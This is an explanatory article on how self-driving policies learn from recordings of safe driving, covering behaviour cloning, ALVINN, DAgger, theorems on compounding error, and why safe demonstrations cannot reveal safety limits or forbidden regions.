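# What normal driving does not teach a driver or a self-driving system

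## How a system learns to drive from recordings, and what safe recordings leave out

Many self-driving systems learn to drive largely by copying people. Developers use cameras and other sensors to record skilled drivers on ordinary trips, then adjust a neural network until its output resembles what the drivers did. Almost all of that driving is uneventful, because skilled drivers seldom crash or even drift out of their lane. The network therefore gets few or no examples of *safety-critical events*, which are crashes, near misses, and situations that become one or the other unless the driver responds correctly. Similarly, a new driver can cover thousands of miles before anything goes wrong, and it is not obvious what the driver learns from them.

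### Copying, trial and error, and two kinds of test

A *policy* is the rule that turns what a driver or a car perceives into a driving action. In self-driving research it is usually a neural network. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey a now common design in which a single network turns camera images, a navigation command and the car's own motion into a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. A *demonstration* is a recorded stretch of expert driving for a policy to copy, and *imitation learning* means training a policy to act as the expert did in the demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use "expert" to mean whoever the policy copies, without assuming that the expert acts optimally.

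The simplest kind of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*. A developer cuts the recordings into N pairs, each made up of a situation o and the action y that the expert took in it, and then searches for the network settings θ that make this average as small as possible:

(1/N) · Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

Here π_θ(oᵢ) is the action the policy proposes in situation i, and L measures how far that action is from the expert's. If the expert passed a cyclist at 15 mph and the policy proposes 20, training adjusts θ so that the next proposal is closer to 15. The sum includes only situations the expert got into. It also doesn't account for consequences, so if L is a plain distance, 5 mph too fast counts as much as 5 mph too slow.

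*Reinforcement learning* needs no expert to copy. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, a scoring rule rates the results, and training makes well-rated behaviour more likely. The policy can discover good actions that no expert demonstrated. It can also learn what follows from a bad action, but it has to take that action to find out. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives unsafe trial and error as one of the standard reasons for imitating an expert instead; another is the difficulty of defining a score for the task.

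Many developers now train a policy by imitation first and then refine it by trial and error. The refinement does not automatically fill the gaps that the demonstrations left. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy fresh from imitation tends to stay close to the demonstrations, and trial and error cannot improve a manoeuvre that the policy never tries. In routine scenes, every attempt also scores about the same, so the policy has little to learn from.

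Researchers test a trained policy in one of two ways. An *open-loop test* compares the policy's predicted actions with a recording, without letting the policy drive, and is easy to run and repeat. In a *closed-loop test* the policy drives, so its actions affect what it meets next. Most closed-loop tests take place in simulators for safety. The two kinds of test can give very different results. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how four leading models handled ordinary 90-degree turns. On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded moments, the models planned 86–95% of the turns successfully. When they drove the car in photorealistic simulators, they passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%.

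Gao and colleagues attribute what NAVSIM misses to the fact that it tests only moments a human driver had reached. Once a policy drives itself, it may get into situations that the recordings don't include. *Distribution shift* is the general name for a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets in use. Open-loop scores still have some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's overall score and a closed-loop driving score, though across only eight methods and with some clear reversals in the ranking.

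### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau encountered the problem of missing situations early in the history of learned driving, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered a converted Chevrolet van. The first version, which Pomerleau (1988) described in *ALVINN*, learned only from simulated road images, without a human driver. Generating 1,200 images took about six hours of computing. A network trained on gently curving artificial roads steered incorrectly on a sharp real bend.

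So Pomerleau switched to what he called training on the fly, which is a form of behaviour cloning. A person drove the van, and the network trained on each camera image as input, with the person's steering direction at that moment as the target output. The network was tiny by present standards, with 960 input units for a 30 by 32 pixel image, 5 hidden units, and 30 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

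*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a flaw in the scheme. Because the person keeps to the middle of the road, "the network will never be presented with situations where it must recover". Driving by itself, the network would sometimes stray and need to steer back.

His first idea was to have the driver swerve on purpose so that the network could learn to steer back. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), he explains why he dropped it. Someone would have had to switch the learning off each time the van left its line and on again for the return, or the network would have learned to swerve off too. The driver would also have had to repeat the swerves in many different settings, which would have been slow, and dangerous in traffic.

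He faked the swerves instead. Software shifted each camera picture sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, to simulate the view from fourteen other positions. The correct steering for each shifted picture was the arc that would take the van from its simulated position to the point the driver was heading for. With these extra pictures, the network learned to follow a road from about five minutes of human driving at 4 mph.

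The fake pictures had to be realistic. Shifting a picture leaves a blank strip at one edge, and Pomerleau's first method of filling it smeared the painted road lines sideways. The length of the smear happened to match the correct steering, so the network learned to rely on it and then drove poorly with real camera pictures, which have no smears. A more realistic filling method cut the steering error on 100 test images by 37%.

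Few gaps in driving recordings are as easy to fill as ALVINN's lack of off-centre pictures. An ordinary picture already contained nearly everything needed to make an off-centre one, and simple geometry gave the correct steering.

### The parked van

Expert drivers slow down beside a van parked at the kerb because a child might step out from behind it, but in the recordings no child ever does.

*Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, a part of Britain's Highway Code, tells drivers to pass parked vehicles slowly because children may run into the road. Driverless cars face the same danger. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026). Waymo said the injuries were minor and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact,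 KQED reported in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

A policy trained by behaviour cloning can learn a good deal from the uneventful recordings. In them, drivers slow down near parked vans, and a policy that copies this faithfully will be going slowly when a child appears. That is useful even if nothing in the policy represents the reason for slowing down. Four other things may still be missing.

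One thing safe recordings leave out is how to recover from the policy's own errors. If a small misjudgement brings the car half a metre closer to the van than any expert came, no demonstration shows what to do from there. Small errors can then grow as each one carries the car into a less familiar position. Current policies tolerate little error in some situations. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees at the entry to a junction, three policies failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Each did so only when the car was rotated towards one side, and that side differed from policy to policy.

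However, a system trained on safe recordings can sometimes still recover from mistakes. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a policy trained in the CARLA simulator on about 3.3 hours of driving with no recovery demonstrations. The policy sometimes got back to the road after large deviations, though there was no other traffic. The training drives began from slightly varied positions, which may have included some off-centre examples. The planned follow-up is to retrain the policy without that variation and compare the results.

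The case of the child is different because the policy has done nothing to cause the danger. The child's feet might be visible under the van a second before the child emerges. If no child ever emerges in the recordings, nothing in them connects the feet with a child emerging. Researchers who study human drivers use the term *hazard perception* for the ability to notice a developing danger early enough to act on it.

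Even if a policy detects the child, it may not have learned an emergency manoeuvre, because everyday driving includes a lot of gentle braking but very little braking at the limit of the tyres and hardly any hard swerving. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes Pomerleau's solution, a second network trained to swerve around obstacles. When this network's output was a sharp turn, it overrode the road-following network. A recent method, *RoG-DAgger* (2026), lets the learner drive until a collision is close, then gives control to an expert program while escape is still possible. The learner then trains on the escape.

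Finally, uneventful recordings don't show how close to harm a driver may go. Suppose the experts pass the van at 15 mph. If a child stepped out six metres ahead, a car that takes a quarter of a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared would stop in about 4.9 metres from that speed. From 20 mph it would need about 8 metres, and would hit the child at roughly 12 mph. Yet a measure that counts only the difference from the experts' speed penalises a copy that passes at 10 mph just as heavily as one that passes at 20. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) made the same point about its own collision-free data, in which the idea of avoiding collisions was only implicit.

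### Absent or merely rare

Recordings may leave out a danger entirely or include it too rarely for a system to learn much from it. ALVINN had both problems. Its recordings contained no off-centre positions, so Pomerleau had to create them artificially. Bends were sometimes too rare. After a long straight stretch, the network would "forget" how to take them and steer straight ahead. To fix this, he only had to keep a store of 200 earlier images and choose which to discard so that left and right turns stayed balanced.

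Pomerleau tested two repairs, training on shifted pictures and keeping a store of old pictures, on 100 metres of bicycle path. A network with neither repair ran off the right-hand side. One trained on shifted pictures stayed on the path but averaged 28.9 centimetres right of centre. Adding the store of old pictures reduced the average to 2.7 centimetres. The training stretch had ended in a long right-hand bend, and Pomerleau blamed the first network's failure on that, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect of missing recovery examples.

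In practice the two conditions overlap. Pomerleau trained another network on less than two miles of highway with grass along the left side, and the network learned to steer by the size of the grass patch. That stretch had no guardrails, and the steering error more than doubled on test pictures where a guardrail replaced the grass. Pomerleau noted that passing cars and bridges might appear in training, but too briefly for the network to learn to handle them. His remedy this time was to add artificial patches to three-quarters of the training pictures, mostly near the edges, so that the network stopped relying on the roadside. The network trained this way drove up to 21.2 miles without human intervention, on a highway where the earlier network had failed after 4 miles.

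If an event happens on average p times per mile, the chance that N miles of recordings contain none is about e^(−pN). For an event that happens once in a million miles, 100,000 miles of recordings will miss it about 90% of the time. Ten million miles will almost certainly include it, with an average of ten examples. But ten examples hardly affect an average taken over ten million miles, so developers must also pick them out and give them extra weight. Engineers call the many events like this, each rare but together common enough to matter, the *long tail*. If the expert's skill keeps an event from ever happening, p is zero and more recording won't help. Someone has to construct the situation, put an expert into it, or add a rule or penalty that does not depend on examples.

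The child behind the van falls partly under each heading. Children run out from behind vans, so a large enough fleet will eventually record it. But the experts in those recordings will mostly have slowed down already, and many will stop with room to spare. As long as the fleet records only careful drivers, the recordings will include almost no cases in which the car arrives too fast.

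## Why small errors carry a copying driver into situations it never saw

A car can reach a parked van too fast or too close purely because of its own earlier mistakes. Researchers use the term *compounding error* for mistakes that grow as each one leads to less familiar situations. Several theorems describe how much the error can grow, and their results range from almost no growth to exponential growth because they make different assumptions about the driver, the car and the demonstrations.

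### The price of a first mistake

The classical result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and in the situations an expert reaches, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. Each bad step costs 1 and each good step costs 0. After its first error the policy may be somewhere no demonstration covers, so the worst case is that every later step is bad as well. An error at step t then costs T − t. Multiplying each of these costs by ε and adding them up gives

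ε · [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1 + 0] = ε · T(T − 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2

Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) derive the bound this way in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, their notes on a lecture by Bagnell. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is about 5 bad steps per drive. The sum overcounts slightly because a drive has only one first error, and the exact figure is 4.8. If the policy corrected each error at once, the expected number of bad steps would be εT, or 0.1. For a drive twice as long, the two figures are about 20 and 0.2.

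The published theorem gives a bound of T²ε, without the factor of one half, and covers any cost between 0 and 1 per step. In some problems the cost does grow with the square of T, so improving the bound requires further assumptions. An open-loop test can't show whether a given problem is one of these. A policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time on recordings might have a total cost of 0.1 or 5.

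Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading T as the time over which one mistake can keep having effects, which may be shorter than the whole trip. For a policy that makes five decisions a second and always returns to its intended path within two seconds of a mistake, T is effectively 10 decisions, however far the car goes.

### DAgger

If the trouble is that demonstrations omit the situations a learner gets itself into, an obvious remedy is to let it get into them and ask the expert what to do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

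1. The expert drives, and a first policy trains on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The policy drives. For every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action the expert would have taken there. The computer stores this label without carrying it out.
3. The labelled situations join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best on a separate check.

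If the policy drifts towards the kerb in one round, the next round's training data include the view from near the kerb and the steering that leads away from it. Keeping the old data preserves the policy's ability to drive in the middle of the lane.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A policy that learned only from a person's laps kept falling off, three or four times a lap by Bagnell's account. More laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, per round, and after 15 rounds the policy had stopped falling off. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The policy that copied it often got stuck right against an obstacle, where the expert had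 never been. Under DAgger the policy also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then labelled those positions, and later policies learned to get free.

DAgger also guarantees that, leaving aside a small constant, the total cost of the best policy it produces is at most uTε above the expert's. Here ε measures errors in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walk across a flat field, where a wrong step does almost no harm, with a walk along a mountain ridge. If u is 1, the bound for the example above is 0.1. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u is as large as T and the bound again grows with the square of T. The proof relies on conditions that hold for simple learners such as linear predictors, though Bagnell reports that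 the method works well in practice without them.

Bagnell took from this work the lesson that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it".

### Labelling on a real road

DAgger requires a half-trained policy to drive, which is fine in a video game but unacceptable in traffic. It can also make the expert's labels worse. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feeling how the car responds, and a person turning a wheel that has no effect gets no such feedback. One version of DAgger makes a weighted random choice at every step between the expert's action and the policy's. The car then seems to the expert to respond late, and people tend to overcorrect. Giving the expert more control makes training safer and the labels better, but an expert with full control is just recording ordinary demonstrations again.

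Kelly and colleagues instead let the policy drive until a person judges that the car is in danger. The person takes over, drives back to safety and returns control, and the researchers add only these recoveries to the training data. The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, the new method learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in later rounds as the policy took over more of the driving. They also used a real car, with simulated obstacles and a second person on board as a safety driver. They warn that the method doesn't suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly spot danger and react. For example, a person could not react quickly enough if a child stepped out from behind a van.

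Recent driving versions of DAgger mostly avoid these problems by running in a simulator, with a program as the expert. The program knows the position of every road user, but its labels can still be poor. *RoG-DAgger* examined the moments before simulated collisions and found that about 30% of the expert's labels would still have led to a crash. One reason was that the expert followed a fixed route and responded to danger mainly by braking, even when only steering around the obstacle would have avoided the crash. The expert may also react to something the learner's cameras don't capture, so the learner has to copy an action without seeing the reason for it.

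### When watching is enough

Despite Bagnell's lesson, many systems learn from recordings alone, and some work well. Foster and colleagues partly explain why. Under certain assumptions, behaviour cloning avoids the quadratic penalty without labels for the learner's own mistakes.

The policy in their analysis gives a probability to every possible action, and training minimises the *logarithmic loss*, log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so training heavily penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a very low probability.

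The proof uses the probability q that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a drive, instead of the probability of a mistake at each step. The two drives are identical until the first disagreement, so q is the same whichever of them is driving. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to estimate q for the policy driving by itself. On average, the policy's penalty exceeds the expert's by at most q times R, where R is the largest possible penalty for a whole drive.

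A simplified case shows why q can be small even when drives are long. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and a developer has a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. A candidate that acts differently from the expert at least once in a fraction q of drives will match all n recorded drives with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−qn). With 10,000 recorded drives of any length, there is a 99% chance that every candidate matching all of them has a q below 0.2%.

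For a deterministic expert, the general bound on the extra cost is 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the most a whole drive can cost, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and n is the number of demonstrations. If each step can cost up to 1, R equals the number of steps, T, so the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². Ross and Bagnell's theorem still holds. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, about 10% of 100-step drives will contain at least one error. Foster and colleagues showed that more demonstrations can reduce that 10% at a rate that doesn't depend on T.

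They also proved that under the same assumptions no interactive method, DAgger included, can do better across the board. They still expect interaction to help in practice, because the assumptions are demanding:

- The candidate policies must include the expert's own, a condition known as *realizability*.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step. If each step has separate ones, the number of candidates grows so fast with T that the quadratic penalty can return.
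- The expert must be deterministic. If the expert's actions vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of T.
- The total cost of a drive must have a known limit.

A driving network meets the condition about shared parameters because one network makes every decision, but realizability is much more doubtful. A human driver hears a siren, remembers the street and makes eye contact with a cyclist, and a policy working from camera images can't reproduce decisions based on information it lacks. If even the best candidate policy differs slightly from the expert at each step, the total error can again grow with T². In experiments where the learner saw less than the expert it copied, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that behaviour cloning got much worse as tasks grew longer and DAgger less so. The paper suggests that the mismatch between learner and expert matters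 more than a shortage of data.

In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same network design as the expert, so it could in principle represent the expert's behavior exactly. As tasks got longer, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's did not grow for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, and it grew only mildly in a simple car game with obstacles. The gap did grow when the task was to close a sequence of brackets correctly, where a longer sequence requires a more complex expert.

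### Errors that grow exponentially

Steering and braking vary by degree, which changes the mathematics of imitation. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study physical systems in which the current state and the action determine the next state, by a rule the learner does not know. They begin with *stable* systems, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. One might expect an imitator's small errors to die away too.

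In some systems, a copying driver's small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Simchowitz and colleagues proved this for imitators that are deterministic and smooth, meaning that the action changes gradually with the situation. Over T steps, such an imitator's error in use is, up to a constant factor, at least 1.05^T times the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's data, until it reaches a ceiling. The multiplier is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200 steps. This holds for any training method that uses only expert data.

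The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each system's state is two numbers, which for a car could be a speed error and a sideways offset. The relevant demonstrations contain various speed errors but no sideways offset, so both systems and both experts behave identically in them. Left alone, each system settles back to zero. System 1 does so only because its two errors interact, and the expert's response to a speed error cancels that interaction. A policy that copies this response therefore needs another response, a, to handle sideways offsets, and no demonstration shows what a should be.

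In one version of the example, each step multiplies the offset by 1.2 + a in system 1 and by −0.95 + a in system 2. The expert for system 1 uses a = −1.2 and the expert for system 2 uses a = 0.95, so each removes an offset in one step. The offset shrinks only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2 in system 1, or between −0.05 and 1.95 in system 2, so no value works for both. With the best compromise, a = −0.125, the offset grows by 7.5% per step in either system. A slight offset is bound to appear because the policy must also copy a complicated curve that a limited number of demonstrations never determines exactly. The learner is like someone who has watched only perfectly centred driving and doesn't know which of two cars, with opposite steering, they are about to drive.

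A learner that knew how the system responds to its actions could avoid this problem by choosing only policies that keep the system stable. Engineers know quite well how a car responds to its steering wheel, and Pomerleau used such knowledge to calculate the correct steering for ALVINN's shifted pictures. The theorem is more worrying where engineers know less, such as how other drivers react when the car pulls out slightly too early.

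Some policies could also avoid the theorem for stable systems. A policy that alternated between the two experts' responses might double the offset at first, but one of the responses would remove it by the second step. Robotics developers already use policies more complex than the theorem assumes, including some that use *action chunking*, which means choosing several actions at a time and carrying them out without taking new observations in between. Simchowitz and colleagues tested some of these on a system built to be difficult. Ordinary behaviour cloning performed worse as training went on, even while its error on unseen expert data fell. Chunks of four or eight actions did better. Random actions beat every learned policy, because the system settles by itself unless something keeps pushing it the wrong way.

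*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes part of the benefit of action chunking to predicting the expert's actions from past states. A policy that decides at every step but uses an older observation reduces the compounding of errors just as much. Relying on older observations is a drawback in traffic, because a car at 30 mph covers almost 7 metres in half a second.

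Simchowitz and colleagues proved a harsher result for unstable systems, where disturbances can grow unless someone corrects them. In some of these systems, the error grows like 2^T, up to a ceiling, for every method that uses only expert data. If the state has enough dimensions, allowing the method randomness, memory or abrupt changes of action does not help. Driving doesn't fit neatly into either the stable or the unstable category. A car with a slightly wrong heading moves steadily away from its line if nobody corrects it, so its error neither fades nor doubles at every step.

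### Why the two results are compatible

Foster and colleagues' bound is useful when q, the chance of ever disagreeing with the expert, is small. It can be small when the policy chooses among a few distinct actions, such as the buttons in a game. But if an expert turns the wheel by 3 degrees and the policy turns it by 3.01, they have disagreed, and this will happen on practically every drive. Then q is 1, and the bound does not rule out the worst possible performance. Simchowitz and colleagues prove the general point that a learner given n exact examples of a gradual curve can bring its typical error down to about 1/n and still never hit the exact value.

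Rounding every steering angle to the nearest degree would make exact agreement possible again, but the rounding errors can also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) takes this approach and looks for ways to limit those errors.

Both papers give worst-case results, and the exponential result applies to systems chosen to be difficult. Foster and colleagues' walking figure had continuous actions, yet its imitators got no worse on longer walks. A developer therefore can't tell from either theorem how quickly a particular driving policy will drift, and has to measure the drift in a closed-loop test.

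### Demonstrations that wander

Simchowitz and colleagues also found that the problem disappears when the expert can correct disturbances and the demonstrations are *well spread*, meaning that their states cover a region smoothly instead of lying along a single line. If the policy is smooth and its training error is small enough, the amount by which it performs worse than the expert then grows at most in proportion to T. This holds for plain behaviour cloning, even in systems that would be unstable without the expert.

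In the two-systems example, a few demonstrations that start slightly to one side would reveal whether the expert responds with −1.2 or 0.95, so the learner would no longer need a compromise. One way to collect such demonstrations is to add small random disturbances to the controls while the expert keeps correcting for them. ALVINN's shifted pictures were an artificial substitute for these demonstrations, as were the perturbed trajectories that Bansal and colleagues used to train ChauffeurNet.

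More recordings of perfectly centred driving add little, as the identical laps in Super Tux Kart showed. But the training data only needs to vary enough to cover the policy's own small errors. In a lane that might mean a few tens of centimetres, which an expert can demonstrate on a test track without coming near a crash.

### Dangers that the policy did not cause

All of these results concern drift that begins with the learner's own errors. They are much less useful when another road user creates the danger, because they average over the drives that took place. In the example with 10,000 recorded drives, a policy could match every recording and still disagree with the expert on about one new drive in 500. Children run out in front of cars far less often than that, so a policy that ignored them completely could satisfy the bound.

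DAgger doesn't fill this gap by itself, because it collects labels only for situations the policy reaches. Those include a child running into the road only if that happens during training or someone programs the simulator to produce it. Varying the car's sideways position in the demonstrations doesn't add this situation to the data either.

The value of u also changes. After a small drift, an expert can usually steer back with little harm done. Passing the parked van slightly too fast does no harm on nearly every drive, but on the rare drive when a child steps out, even an expert who takes over at that moment may be unable to stop in time.

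## What safe examples cannot reveal about danger

Even if a policy copied its experts perfectly, its developers wouldn't know how close to another car it could safely go. They need to know this distance for situations where the policy can't do what the experts did, such as when another driver has just pulled in front of it. Recordings of safe driving often can't show what it is, no matter how many there are.

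### The two-second gap

Suppose that every driver in a set of motorway recordings travels at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and stays two seconds, or 60 metres, behind the car in front. A gap counts as unsafe here if the follower would hit the car in front when that car brakes as hard as it can. Gaps might become unsafe below 0.5 seconds (15 metres) or below 1.5 seconds (45 metres). Nobody in the recordings comes closer than 60 metres, so the recordings would be the same in either case.

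Bayes' rule gives the effect of the recordings on a developer's beliefs:

new odds = old odds × P(recordings if the limit is 1.5 s) / P(recordings if the limit is 0.5 s)

The fraction equals 1 whether there are ten recordings or ten million, so a developer who started out thinking the two limits equally likely should still think so after seeing them. Statisticians call a quantity *unidentified* when different values of it predict the same data.

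When another car pulls in and leaves a gap of one second, the right response depends on the smallest safe gap. If that is 0.5 seconds, the self-driving car can ease off gently. If it is 1.5 seconds, the self-driving car is in danger until the gap reopens, and firmer braking may be worth the risk from traffic behind. A policy trained by behaviour cloning will produce a response in either case, but nothing in the recordings it learned from ensures that the response is right.

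The argument holds only if the drivers would have kept a two-second gap whatever the true limit was. If the limit affects what drivers do, a developer who knows how it affects them can estimate the limit from their behaviour.

### Assumptions that would settle it

Engineers can use physics to calculate a safe following gap without any recordings of danger. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap equal to its reaction time, which might be 0.5 seconds for a computer and 1.5 seconds for a person. If the follower has weaker brakes, it needs a longer gap. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared behind one that brakes at 8 needs about 8 metres more. Recordings of uneventful driving don't show reaction times or how hard the cars can brake, but engineers can measure both on a test track.

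A developer could instead assume that the drivers are optimal, meaning they follow as closely as they safely can. A two-second gap then implies that the minimum safe gap is two seconds, and both of the original guesses are wrong. But if the drivers habitually left a margin, the minimum safe gap is shorter than two seconds.

Something like this may happen with real data. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) inferred a following limit from about 100 recorded trajectories on German motorways. Their method and two others put it at roughly 3 to 4.5 seconds, measured between the centres of the cars. These estimates are well above what the braking calculation gives for an alert driver with good brakes, but nobody can check their accuracy because the true limit for those drivers is unknown. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in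 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same collection of recordings but avoids this problem because the researchers set the limit themselves, at 20 metres.

A stated cost of collision helps a developer estimate the risk drivers perceive, if drivers weigh that cost against their time. Suppose a driver values following 0.1 seconds closer at a penny per trip, and a collision costs £100,000. If the driver chooses a two-second gap, they must believe that following 0.1 seconds closer would add a crash risk of about one in ten million per trip. This gives the slope of the driver's perceived risk curve at two seconds. To find the risk at 1.5 or 0.5 seconds, the developer also has to know the curve's shape.

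### What a detour reveals

Researchers in *constraint inference* try to work out which limits an expert respects from what the expert avoids. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reason that if an optimal expert passes up a path that scores better on the expert's objective, that path must break some rule. Their method requires knowing what the expert is trying to minimise and how the vehicle moves. It generates these better-scoring paths, marks each as forbidden somewhere along its length, and looks for maps of the forbidden area that fit.

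One example uses a grid of 25 squares, each either safe or forbidden, which allows 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible maps. Four safe demonstrations left eight squares unvisited, so 2⁸ = 256 maps remained. Taking into account the shorter paths that the expert had passed up reduced the number to three. No further demonstration could reduce it to one, because two squares were still uncertain and no shortcut passed through only one of them.

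Chou and colleagues also proved a general limit on the method. It can show that a place is forbidden only if some path through it would have better met the expert's goal, and it is the only place on that path that could be forbidden. Any path into the middle of a forbidden area crosses the edge first, so the edge alone could explain why the expert avoided that path. The method can therefore prove a place forbidden only if it lies within one time step's travel of the edge. For a car that travels at 30 metres per second and makes ten decisions a second, that is three metres. If an expert who minimises distance drives in a straight line, the drive gives no information about forbidden places, because no shorter path existed.

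A detour shows that an area is off limits only if the expert would otherwise have driven through it. A driver who steers round a pothole gives evidence about the pothole, but not about a ditch ten metres from the road, since nobody had a reason to drive there.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to measure how strongly recorded trips suggest that a place is forbidden. In their model, people are more likely to choose better routes. Suppose the model predicts that, with nothing forbidden, a share m of trips would pass through some place, but none of N recorded trips does. Assuming that the place is forbidden then makes the recordings more probable by a factor of 1/(1 − m)ᴺ. With 20 recorded trips, the factor is about a million if half of all trips would have passed through the place. If only one in 10,000 would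 have, the factor is 1.002, which is practically no evidence. In one of their simulated tests, diagonal moves up and to the left were forbidden. The method missed this rule because the goal was to the right, so such moves would have been rare even if they were allowed.

Scobee and Sastry's method located a real obstacle from the paths of 16 volunteers who walked around it, though it also marked three squares of clear floor as forbidden. To estimate where people would have walked without the obstacle, they used recordings of people crossing the same floor when it was absent. Driving has no equivalent, because nobody can record how closely people would follow the car ahead if collisions did no harm.

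When several explanations fit, researchers choose between them according to their own preferences. If any set of actions may count as forbidden, Scobee and Sastry's score is always best when everything that nobody did is forbidden, which would put the limit for following another car at two seconds. They avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping early. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a common preference for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

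Real drivers are not optimal either. Chou and colleagues collected demonstrations from people in a driving simulator and treated a path as certainly forbidden only if it scored more than 10% lower than the person's path on the quantity being minimized. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method for inferring constraints from safe demonstrations alone, without a known model of the vehicle. The method learns how the vehicle moves from the demonstrations, then varies the expert's actions and keeps the variations that would have earned a higher reward. The paper proves that if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, every such variation breaks a constraint. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred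 and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that also used recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. Simulated vehicles that planned with the inferred maps still spent 4–9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 0–6% for vehicles that had the true maps and sometimes cut corners.

Two of the limitations that Zhang and colleagues list matter a great deal for driving. The developer has to know the expert's reward, and the results depend on how well the learned model predicts motion in situations the demonstrations don't cover. In the car-following example, a model trained only on two-second gaps would have to predict what happens at a one-second gap.

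### Crashes and the moments before them

Even perfect inference from safe driving could not distinguish a crash from a state in which a crash is unavoidable. A car two metres from a wall and moving towards it at 30 metres per second hasn't hit it yet, but no driver could prevent the impact. Safe drivers avoid that state as well as the crash itself. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that an expert who avoids only failure behaves identically to one who also avoids every state from which failure is inevitable. Constraint inference therefore finds the larger set, which contains both the failures and the states that inevitably lead to them.

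The size of that region depends on the vehicle. Qadri and colleagues ran constraint inference on about 200 simulated drives round a circular obstacle, once with an agile car and once with a sluggish one. The inferred region was larger for the sluggish car. An agile car that respected the sluggish car's limits would be needlessly cautious. Similarly, limits inferred from people who take 1.5 seconds to react would be too strict for a computer that takes 0.5. One remedy they suggest is to collect demonstrations from several different vehicles and forbid only what all of them avoid.

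### When nobody knows what the driver wants

Most of these methods assume that the developer knows the expert's goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is used to infer the goal from behaviour, but more than one goal can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits every recording. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the *feasible set* as all the rewards that an observed expert might be pursuing. If the constraints are also unknown, even more explanations fit. A driver who goes slowly past a school may be respecting a limit or may simply like driving slowly.

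Demonstrations from imperfect drivers can be useful. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), adding demonstrations from people who perform suboptimally can rule out some of the rewards that remain possible.

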